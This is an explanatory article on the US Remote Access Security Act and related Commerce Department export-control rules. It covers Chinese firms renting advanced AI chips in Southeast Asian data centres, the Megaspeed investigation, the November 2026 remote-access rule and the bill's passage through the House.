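# The Remote Access Security Act and the House Foreign Affairs Committee: export controls on rented AI chips

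## Why could Chinese firms rent chips they were not allowed to buy?

The Remote Access Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would let the Commerce Department require a licence when a foreign person uses controlled American technology, especially advanced AI chips, over a network. The House of Representatives passed versions of it in September 2024 and January 2026, but neither has become law. In November 2026, the department issued its own rule on remote access.

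Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the best AI chips by controlling where the chips go. A Chinese company that could not buy them could still rent them from a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia. For most of that time renting was legal because of how American law defines an "export".

### What counts as an export

The United States controls exports through a licensing system, under powers Congress set out in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, uses those powers to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most exports don't need a licence. Whether one is required depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS also announces how it will review licence applications. It may consider them case by case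 or apply a presumption of denial, which means it will usually refuse them.

The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) that these rules cover everything inside the United States, American-made items anywhere in the world, and many foreign products with enough American content or technology in them. So an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian server hall is still "subject to the EAR", but a licence can be required only if someone does one of the things the law regulates. In a rule notice in the Federal Register (2026), BIS lists the main ones under ECRA as exports, reexports (from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Sending controlled technical data abroad also counts as an export, as does releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States.

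In each of these cases, somebody receives an item or knowledge of how to make or use one. When an engineer in Hangzhou logs in to a server in Malaysia, the chip stays there while the engineer sends data across the border and receives the results.

### Three letters about the cloud

BIS reached the same conclusion in advisory opinions to companies. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered a company's question about how the EAR applied to cloud computing. It said that selling computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The provider therefore has no duty to ask about a customer's nationality and is not the exporter of any results the customer takes away.

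BIS kept two exceptions. A provider that sends the customer controlled software or manuals is exporting them. Americans also need a licence to provide any service they know will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Being aware of a high probability that the service will help in this way counts as knowing.

BIS had restricted remote access before, as a condition of an export. A licence exception for computers, known as APP, already barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines "either physically or computationally". The company argued that a cloud spreads its work over many machines, so nobody can tell which user is on which one. In one of its answers, BIS agreed that the restriction did not apply in that situation.

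The 2011 opinion dealt with cloud companies' foreign engineers, who can see what customers store. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS decided that the provider needs no licence for these engineers because it is not the exporter of its customers' data. Nixon Peabody (2011), another law firm, pointed out at the time that the opinions covered only a few scenarios and left the burden of compliance on the user. Putting that burden on the user did little for chip controls, because a Chinese company training its own model on its own data is ordinarily not exporting American technology either.

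The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning from computing power to software. If a customer runs a program on the provider's server and never downloads it, no software is exported. BIS applied this even when the server was abroad, and even to foreign governments using certain encryption programs that they would have needed a licence to download.

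These letters dealt with particular facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might create different obligations. They were also nearly all the guidance available. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that no other principal American export agency had issued formal guidance on cloud computing. The cloud industry developed on the understanding that using a computer remotely does not count as exporting it.

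### The chip controls and the route around them

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. A year later it tightened the thresholds to cover slower models that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers, and extended the requirement to companies anywhere with a Chinese headquarters or parent. From then on Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to take delivery of a controlled chip, as Alibaba did in China.

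A data centre company with no Chinese parent, in a country such as Malaysia or Indonesia, could buy the chips lawfully, install them, and sell time on them to a customer in China.

A deal in Jakarta shows how Chinese firms could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* relays Wall Street Journal reporting on INF Tech, a Chinese start-up whose founder also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 server racks, each with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (2,304 in total), for about US$100 million. Indosat went ahead with the purchase only after Aivres, a server maker in California, had found INF Tech as the client and INF Tech had signed. The racks were in place by October 2025.

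Estimates of the whole trade are rougher. Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*, summarises a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them, about a third, and ByteDance and Alibaba were among the users. American investors had put nearly US$7.5 billion into firms with Chinese ties that build, supply or run data centres in the region. The count of 29 does not separate Chinese part-owners from Chinese customers or show how much computing power Chinese firms rented.

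### Megaspeed

In the best-documented case, a Singapore company called Megaspeed rented out chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, which the rules allowed. American investigators also suspect that some of its chips went to China, in violation of the rules.

Megaspeed took its present name in March 2023, and its assets rose from US$33 million that year to US$3 billion in 2024, according to *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters profile published by AsiaOne. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, puts the company's imports of Nvidia hardware at US$4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. Thairath Online names Alibaba among the key clients that rent Nvidia chips from Megaspeed.

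Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, nominally worth US$13.3 billion, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest. The total includes deposits, loans and overlapping deals, so it is not a sales figure. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, appears repeatedly as a customer for computing services. Two entries from March 2025 list US$2.12 billion for 615 systems and US$1.52 billion for 440 more, under an agreement running to March 2028.

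Both sums come to about US$3.45 million a system. Indosat paid roughly US$3.1 million for each of its 72-chip racks, so these were probably racks of the same kind, which would mean up to 76,000 chips if the two entries do not overlap. It would also mean that Alibaba was putting up enough money to pay for the hardware outright. That would blur the distinction between renting and buying, since the 2023 rules were meant to stop shipments of restricted chips acquired on Chinese firms' behalf. But according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), the documents do not identify end users, confirm remote use by Chinese firms, or show hardware reaching China.

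The suspicion of smuggling rests on other evidence, much of it about missing chips. Epoch AI, a research group, interprets Bloomberg's reporting as suggesting that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Tom Cotton's office wrote that officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes and that executives were mostly based in China. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. If the US government had not licensed those chips, someone smuggled them. Her link to the data centre does not prove that they came from Megaspeed's stock.

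Nvidia had said earlier that it found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, a phrase quoted in CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

The official investigation of Megaspeed moved slowly. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports the Commerce and Justice departments' chronology. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later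 took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Even so, the internal records include a US$804 million order for 249 Blackwell systems from Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The order is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling. The seller was Aivres, which brokered the Jakarta deal. Reuters could not establish which of the listed transactions went through.

Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role, and the authorities barred her from returning. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

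The case became famous because Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with her. He returned to the job 11 days later. Reuters could not verify those reports or her alleged links to the Chinese government, and Beijing denies the accusations. The case also drew attention to the delay. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent faulted Commerce for acting late, and that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

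On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. They now need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), but did not assert that any diversion had happened. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", according to Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026). DayOne, a data centre landlord, cut its ties with Speedmatrix, as Malaysiakini reported in *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

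The two allegations call for different remedies. Shipping a controlled chip to China without a licence was already illegal, and a law on remote access would add little to that prohibition. The Act addresses rental contracts like Alibaba's.

### Earlier attempts to regulate renting

Commerce first tried to gather information about who was renting the chips. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report any who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers over malicious cyber activity, not on ECRA. It covered American providers and the foreign resellers of their services, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian firm renting out its own servers. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

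In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to almost the whole world, with exceptions for close allies, and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. The rule would have left fewer chips to rent in Malaysia. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

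BIS published guidance on the same day about training AI models for companies from Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Supplying chips or computing services for such training could require a licence if the supplier knew the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This was similar to the exception in the 2009 letter and had the same weakness, because a provider renting chips to Alibaba for a commercial chatbot did not know of any such use and had little reason to investigate.

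Then, in January 2026, BIS loosened one of the controls on physical sales. Under its notice in the Federal Register, BIS reviews applications to ship Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from the United States to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. To qualify, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must list any remote users who are, or whose parent companies are, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

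So BIS can regulate remote use when it has a licence to attach conditions to, much as it once did with exception APP. After the change, a Chinese company could apply for H200s at home and expect its application to be considered, while its subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips. Until the November rule, either could rent newer and faster Blackwell chips in Jakarta without applying for a licence.

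## What would the Act change, and what has Commerce already done without it?

The Act would let BIS require a licence for the rental itself by adding "remote access" to the transactions that ECRA already covers. The November rule, which BIS issued without the Act, controls the chips instead. Anyone who ships a chip to a data centre, or puts a chip already there to a new use, needs a licence if they know the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese firms.

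### What counts as remote access

The House first passed the *Remote Access Security Act* in 2024 as H.R. 8152, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025 as H.R. 2683. The version the House passed on 12 January 2026 mostly inserts a few words at a time into existing sections of ECRA, and the important addition is a definition.

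Under that definition, remote access is a foreign person's access to an item through a network connection from a different location. The access must be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent". The Secretary of Commerce must also have determined that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The four states of mind come from American criminal law, which uses them to rank blame. People act purposefully when they intend a result and knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing. They are reckless if they disregard a risk they know about, and negligent if they miss one that a reasonable person would have noticed. An engineer in Hangzhou who orders H100s by name has accessed them purposefully. One who rents unnamed "GPU capacity" from a reseller, at a speed only a controlled chip could reach, has probably been at least negligent. The definition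 excludes only users who had no reason to suspect anything. Oddly, the four terms describe the foreign user's access, not how carefully the data centre checked its customers, so BIS would have to decide what they mean for a provider.

In export law, "foreign person" includes anyone who is not an American citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee, and any company not organised under American law. The term covers a French start-up as well as Alibaba.

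The definition is just as broad about the item, which can be any hardware, software or technology that ECRA covers. The bill never mentions chips or AI, and it lists the internet and cloud computing only as examples of a network connection. The item can also be in the United States, so a server in Virginia would qualify.

The Secretary's finding narrows the Act's reach. It is part of the definition, so nothing counts as remote access until the Secretary has made it. But the Secretary need only find that the use "could pose" a serious risk, and the bill gives no criteria for judging that. The bill also does not specify whether the Secretary decides once for a whole class of chips or separately for each kind of use.

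A final sentence keeps ECRA's existing rule that only wilful violations are crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Without that sentence, a prosecutor might argue that Congress had made careless access a crime. Careless violations could still lead to large civil fines, which do not require wilfulness.

### A power, with the controls left for later

The rest of H.R. 2683 applies ECRA's existing export provisions to remote access. BIS could issue or refuse licences for it. The ban on false statements made to bring about an export would also cover those made to obtain remote access. Commerce could bar violators from using controlled items remotely or providing such use to others, so both renters and data centres could face this penalty.

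The bill would not by itself make any rental illegal or require anyone to get a new licence. BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items, which users and how much computing power to cover, and the bill sets no deadline for them.

The bill would require the Secretary to keep the House Foreign Affairs Committee (the Committee) and the Senate Banking Committee "fully and currently informed" of any planned regulations on remote access. The Secretary would have to explain the security risk, how the regulations address it and how they might affect the American economy, in a classified setting if necessary. The committees could not veto the regulations, because the bill states that BIS does not need their approval.

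### The House and Senate texts

The *Remote Access Security Act* as Lawler introduced it (2025) was looser than the version the House passed. It specified no state of mind, required no finding of risk and imposed no duty to inform Congress. It also let the Secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation, a power the House removed before passing the bill.

Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced a narrower bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. It is also called the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

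| | H.R. 2683 as introduced | H.R. 2683 as passed | S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Which items | Anything within ECRA's reach | Anything within ECRA's reach | Only items on BIS's Commerce Control List |
| What kind of access | Any network connection, plus anything BIS adds | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure used from outside the United States |
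| Finding of risk | None | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Risks listed | No | No | Yes, as examples |
| End date | None | None | 10 years after enactment |

S. 3519 lists three kinds of risk. One is training AI models that make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, carry out automated cyberattacks or evade human control. The second is gaining access to tools for offensive cyber operations, and the third is surveillance designed to undermine human rights. "Such as" introduces the list, so the Secretary could act on other risks too.

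The word "demonstrated" may limit BIS more than the list does. H.R. 2683 would let the Secretary act on what a rented cluster might be used for, while S. 3519 would require evidence that the use of the item had already shown a serious risk. That evidence is hard to get when the cloud provider can't see the customer's work. The Senate bill is also limited to "cloud infrastructure", meaning raw computing power on which customers run their own software, so it wouldn't cover a Chinese company using a finished program on someone else's servers.

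Rep. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor of H.R. 2683, mixed up the two bills on the House floor. He said that remote access "is defined as access by foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and gave three examples of dangerous activity that closely match the list in S. 3519 (*Congressional Record*, 2026). The text that the House was about to pass has neither the country limit nor the list. He was right that Commerce could require a licence from a Chinese firm renting chips overseas, but the bill would also let it require one from a Canadian firm.

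### The November rule

BIS filed its rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. (BIS now uses "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI.)

The main part is an end-use control, so the need for a licence depends on what the chips will be used for. As BIS explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will give certain firms "a significant volume of computing power". These are firms headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. The control applies wherever the data centre is, and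 whether the access is direct or indirect. BIS will review applications case by case.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a significant volume is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The rule adds up TPP across a data centre and any "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share work and copy data as a single whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit just by spreading one cluster over two buildings. The EAR often disregard small amounts of American content in foreign goods, but not under this control, so building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid it either.

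The rule also covers chips that arrived before anyone planned to rent them to a Chinese firm. If a data centre starts providing Chinese firms with computing power above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

The rule gives data centres until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence for services that were already running. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt from the end-use control. ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on such a system, could presumably keep renting chips to run it but not to train a frontier language model.

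The rule also now requires a licence to send advanced chips, whatever their end use, to five countries where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company could bring chips into Malaysia without a licence and still need one to rent a large cluster to Alibaba.

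### Where BIS found the authority

BIS relies on ECRA as it stands. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Commerce cited the statute as its ground for issuing the rule without first publishing a proposal and taking comments. The "interim final" rule is in force during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Shipping a chip to Malaysia is an export or a reexport, and BIS has long required licences for shipments with a dangerous end use. The rule treats supplying computing power to Chinese firms as another such end use. It also covers changes of use in which the chip doesn't move, because the EAR define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use or end user. A Malaysian data centre that switches its servers from local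 customers to a Chinese one has therefore made a transfer.

This reasoning leaves the old advisory opinions partly intact. The law firm Wiley (2026) concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but does not "entirely upend" it. Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself.

That may explain the unusual penalty for existing services. A data centre that rented the same chips to the same Chinese firm before and after 19 November has not exported anything or changed how the chips are used. BIS threatens to cut off the data centre's future supply of chips, which its existing powers allow, but does not describe continuing the service as a violation in itself.

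### One rental, before and after

Suppose a firm with its headquarters in China rents 1,000 Nvidia H100s from a Malaysian data centre that has no Chinese parent.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. By Nvidia's published figures, the fastest H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. BIS put the H200, which has the same processing speed and more memory, in its class of chips below 21,000 TPP in January 2026, and that fits. The 12,000,000 threshold therefore falls at about 760 chips. A thousand of them come to 15,800,000, well over the line. (A slower plug-in version of the H100 has a TPP of about 12,100, so a thousand of those would only just cross it.)

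Before the November rule, the rental ordinarily required no licence, though buying the chips would have required one. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated that the requirement covers chips "for entities headquartered in" D:5 countries or Macau.

The word "for" leaves room for argument, since a data centre operator might buy chips only because a Chinese customer has promised to rent them all. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS's November rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments used by Chinese firms. BIS may disagree with some operators who thought their old contracts were lawful.

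Under the November rule, the answer depends on when the chips and the customer arrived:

- If an exporter ships the chips now for this customer, it needs a licence both because of the end use and because they are going to Malaysia.
- If the chips are already there and the data centre takes on the customer now, the data centre needs a licence for the change of use.
- If the rental was already running before the rule came out, the data centre has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

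H.R. 2683 would not itself add a licence requirement. It would let BIS require a licence for the rental in all three cases, after a finding of serious risk and a new regulation, without having to identify a shipment or a change of use.

If the firm rents 500 chips, the total is about 7,900,000 TPP. That is below the threshold, so the data centre doesn't need a licence to rent out chips that are already in Malaysia. Shipping 500 new ones there still requires a licence, unless they are for a company with American headquarters. If a second Chinese firm rents another 500 in the same building, it is unclear whether the two rentals are added together, which would put them over the threshold. BIS's summary of the rule refers both to computing power supplied to "an entity" and to "companies". The Act has no threshold, so BIS could use it to cover rentals of as few as five chips.

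Last, suppose the 1,000 chips are in Virginia. A Chinese firm logging in from Hangzhou needed no licence before November and appears to need none now. The new control applies to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, none of which takes place when the chips stay in Virginia, and BIS describes its target as "overseas data centers". Both H.R. 2683 and S. 3519 would let BIS regulate this rental, although the Senate bill would not cover a Chinese employee who logged in from California.

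### What the Act would add

BIS could tighten the rule for small rentals without Congress. It chose the figure of 12,000,000 and could lower it under the same powers. The rule also lets the Secretary add countries to the five-country list, so extending the list does not require the Act.

BIS has little power over chips that stay in the United States, because its authority is over exports. The Act would fill that gap. As BIS pushes more Chinese customers out of Malaysian data centres, they have more reason to look for capacity in American ones. The Act would also let BIS ban an existing overseas service outright, whereas it now threatens to cut off the data centre's future supply of chips.

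A later administration could repeal the November rule, much as this one abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, and it could repeal regulations made under the Act just as easily. H.R. 2683 would let BIS control remote access but would not require it to keep any particular control. S. 3519 would end that power after ten years.

The Act would mainly protect such controls in court. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual judicial review of agency rules, so a data centre challenging a control would have to show something more basic, such as that BIS had exceeded its statutory authority. BIS's weakest point is probably that it treats a new customer as a "transfer" of chips that have not moved. A challenger could also quote the Act's sponsor, Lawler, who told the House that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access". If Congress passed the Act, BIS could reissue the control as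 a regulation of remote access and would no longer need the transfer argument.

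## How far has the bill got in Congress?

The House has passed the Act twice, but the Senate has not passed it. House rules assign export controls to the Foreign Affairs Committee, so a bill that amends ECRA starts there. Senate rules assign them to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which spends most of its time on banks, mortgages and financial markets. A bill usually goes no further without a markup, the meeting at which committee members amend it and vote on sending it to the full chamber. In both chambers, the committee's chair largely decides which bills get one.

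### The first attempt

Lawler, the sponsor, sits on the Committee. The House passed his first version, H.R. 8152, in September 2024 (the law firm Akin's *Remote Access Bill Passes House*, 2024), as part of a package of bills about China that Speaker Mike Johnson was promoting. Senators had introduced similar legislation, but the Senate had less than four months left, with a presidential election in between, and passed neither bill before that Congress ended in January 2025.

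### Two days in committee, nine months waiting

Lawler reintroduced the bill on 7 April 2025. Two days later, the Committee approved an amended text by 51 votes to 0, according to the U.S. Congress record of the bill.

*Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously* (2025), from Congressman Mike Lawler's office, lists ten cosponsors, five from each party. They include John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, who then led their parties on the House's special committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Others joined later, and *Remote Access Security Act of 2025*, a page from the American Institute of Physics, lists eight Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors.

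The House passed a tighter text than the one Lawler introduced. The Committee probably made at least some of the changes at the markup, but others may have been negotiated during the nine months the bill then waited for a vote in the full House.

In November 2025, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who chairs the Committee's South and Central Asia Subcommittee, held a hearing on loopholes in export controls. He later told the House that the hearing had covered problems like remote access at length.

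### One bill, two explanations

The bill reached the House floor on 12 January 2026, and Lawler thanked Johnson and the majority leader, Steve Scalise, for getting it there. The House considered it under "suspension of the rules", a fast procedure for bills that leaders expect to pass easily. Debate lasts at most 40 minutes and members can't offer amendments, but the bill needs two thirds of the votes cast. The debate took almost 14 minutes, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026), a blog post from that evening. All four speakers supported the bill.

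The speakers agreed about the problem, which Huizenga summed up as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." They disagreed about who had let it continue. In the U.S. Congress transcript, the three Republican speakers blame China and laws that had fallen behind the technology, and none of them mentions President Trump.

Gabe Amo, the Rhode Island Democrat who led the debate for his party, credited President Biden with "unprecedented export controls" on China and Russia. He said the AI Diffusion Rule was imperfect but was meant to stop America's adversaries from using American chips remotely, and that Trump had rescinded it without a replacement. Amo also accused Trump of loosening controls on chips for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to enrich himself and his friends. No Republican answered him, and Lawler closed the debate by thanking members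 of both parties.

Both sides could support the bill because it gives Commerce a power without requiring Commerce to use it. Huizenga praised the "authority and flexibility" that the bill would give to "all administrations". Amo said, wrongly, that it "demands that the administration act". Democrats who wanted to force Trump to act voted for the bill even though it leaves the decision to his Commerce Secretary.

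Amo also described existing law more cautiously than Lawler did. Amo said only that the law does not "explicitly cover" remote access, which leaves more room for the authority that BIS claimed ten months later. Someone challenging the November rule could quote Lawler's words against it.

### The 22 votes against

After a voice vote, the presiding officer judged that two thirds of members were in favour. Lawler asked for a recorded vote anyway, and the House held it that evening. The roll call in the Congressional Record (2026) shows 369 members in favour, 22 against and 39 not voting. The bill needed 261 of the 391 votes cast to pass.

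All 202 Democrats who voted supported the bill, as did 167 of the 189 Republicans. The House Republican Cloakroom, the office that keeps Republican members informed about votes, gives this breakdown in its *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026).

The 22 Republicans who voted no were:

- Andy Biggs, Eli Crane and Paul Gosar of Arizona
- Michael Cloud, Chip Roy and Keith Self of Texas
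- Aaron Bean and Greg Steube of Florida
- Sheri Biggs and Ralph Norman of South Carolina
- Tim Burchett and Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee
- Lauren Boebert (Colorado), Josh Brecheen (Oklahoma), Eric Burlison (Missouri), Andrew Clyde (Georgia), Mark Harris (North Carolina), Clay Higgins (Louisiana), Thomas Massie (Kentucky), Mary Miller (Illinois), Barry Moore (Alabama) and Scott Perry (Pennsylvania)

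None of the 22 spoke in the debate. In the next vote, minutes later, 20 of them (all but Bean and Moore) also voted against a bill to extend duty-free treatment for imports from certain African countries, which the House was considering under the same procedure. Much of the opposition may therefore have come from members who often vote against bills that leaders bring up this way and had no particular objection to chip controls. Some members were also undecided until late. Brecheen switched from yes to no while voting was open, and two other Republicans, Bob Onder and Brad Knott, switched from no to yes.

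### Waiting for the Banking Committee

The Senate received H.R. 2683 and referred it to the Banking Committee. The bill was still there in April 2026, according to a U.S. Congress record copied that month. S. 3519, the narrower Senate bill of December 2025, falls under the same committee.

Even with the Banking Committee's support, a modest bill can struggle to get a vote in the Senate. The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block that. Otherwise the bill may need several days of floor time and 60 votes to end debate, and Senate leaders save that time for bills they consider more important.

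On the night of the House vote, Chemical Facility Security News predicted that the Act would get neither floor time nor unanimous consent in the Senate. It said the bill was not important enough for the first and had too much opposition for the second, so it could become law only as part of a bill that Congress had to pass. Only 22 of the 391 votes in the House were against the Act, which is weak evidence of strong opposition. But Lawler did then look for a must-pass bill to include it in.

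### The defence bill

He chose the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets military policy and authorises military spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach other measures to it. ECRA became law in 2018 as part of that year's NDAA.

In June 2026, Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the whole Act to the House's defence bill for fiscal year 2027, using essentially the text that the House had passed in January. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Committee, also filed a chip amendment. According to House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026), Mast's amendment would have made BIS require licences for exports of certain integrated circuits.

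Neither proposal seems to have reached a vote. Members filed more than 1,300 amendments, and the House Rules Committee allowed the House to consider only a little over 300, which it printed in its report. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of those amendments and their results, has nothing on remote access, nothing led by Lawler and no sign of Mast's chip proposal, although its numbering skips 43.

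The House had already shown its support in a vote. Attaching the Act to the defence bill would have let Lawler bring it into negotiations that the Senate could not easily avoid.

The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). At the time, the trade association ASA expected the Senate to take up its own version in the autumn, with votes on a compromise probably after the November elections (*FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

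In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to pass a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists documents from the House's work on the bill but no compromise text.

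The Act could still get into a final defence bill, either through the Senate's version or in the negotiations between the chambers. The leaders of the two Armed Services committees usually work out the compromise in private and can add measures that neither chamber put in its own bill. But they normally seek agreement from the committees with jurisdiction over those measures, so the Senate Banking Committee would probably have a say.

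Congress can leave a measure out of the annual defence bill despite concern about China, as it did the previous year. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the agreed bill for fiscal 2026 restricted American investment in advanced technologies in China and other adversarial countries, but omitted the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers give American buyers priority over customers in China.

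### The January deadline

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. H.R. 2683 and S. 3519 will lapse unless Congress passes one of them, on its own or inside another bill, in the weeks that remain. The House's January 2026 vote will not carry over, so a member would have to introduce the bill again, and the Committee and the full House would normally have to approve it again. Those steps took just over a year after H.R. 8152 lapsed.

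Democrats won the House in the November 2026 elections, so they will control the Committee and choose its chair from January 2027. The post usually goes to the party's senior member on the Committee, who was Gregory Meeks of New York when the House voted on the bill in January 2026. Amo credited Meeks and Mast with working together to get the bill through the Committee, and no Democrat voted against it on the floor, so the new majority has little obvious reason to block it.

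The Committee may want a stronger bill, though. Amo complained that the administration had failed to act, and if the Committee agrees with him, it could try to require controls on remote access instead of just allowing them. President Trump would have to sign such a bill, or two thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. Even without a new law, the new chair will be able to call BIS officials to hearings on how they are enforcing the November rule.

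Democrats also won the Senate, so the Banking Committee will get a new chair. That alone may not help the Act, which has stalled in the Senate under both parties. Democrats had the majority there when H.R. 8152 lapsed, and Republicans have had it since H.R. 2683 was introduced.

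## Who supports the Act, who objects, and how strong are their arguments?

Outside Congress, the Act's supporters include campaign groups concerned about China or the risks of AI. In a February 2026 letter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and the heads of two smaller groups urged senators to pass it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate*, 2026). FDD Action, a foreign policy advocacy group, endorsed it in June.

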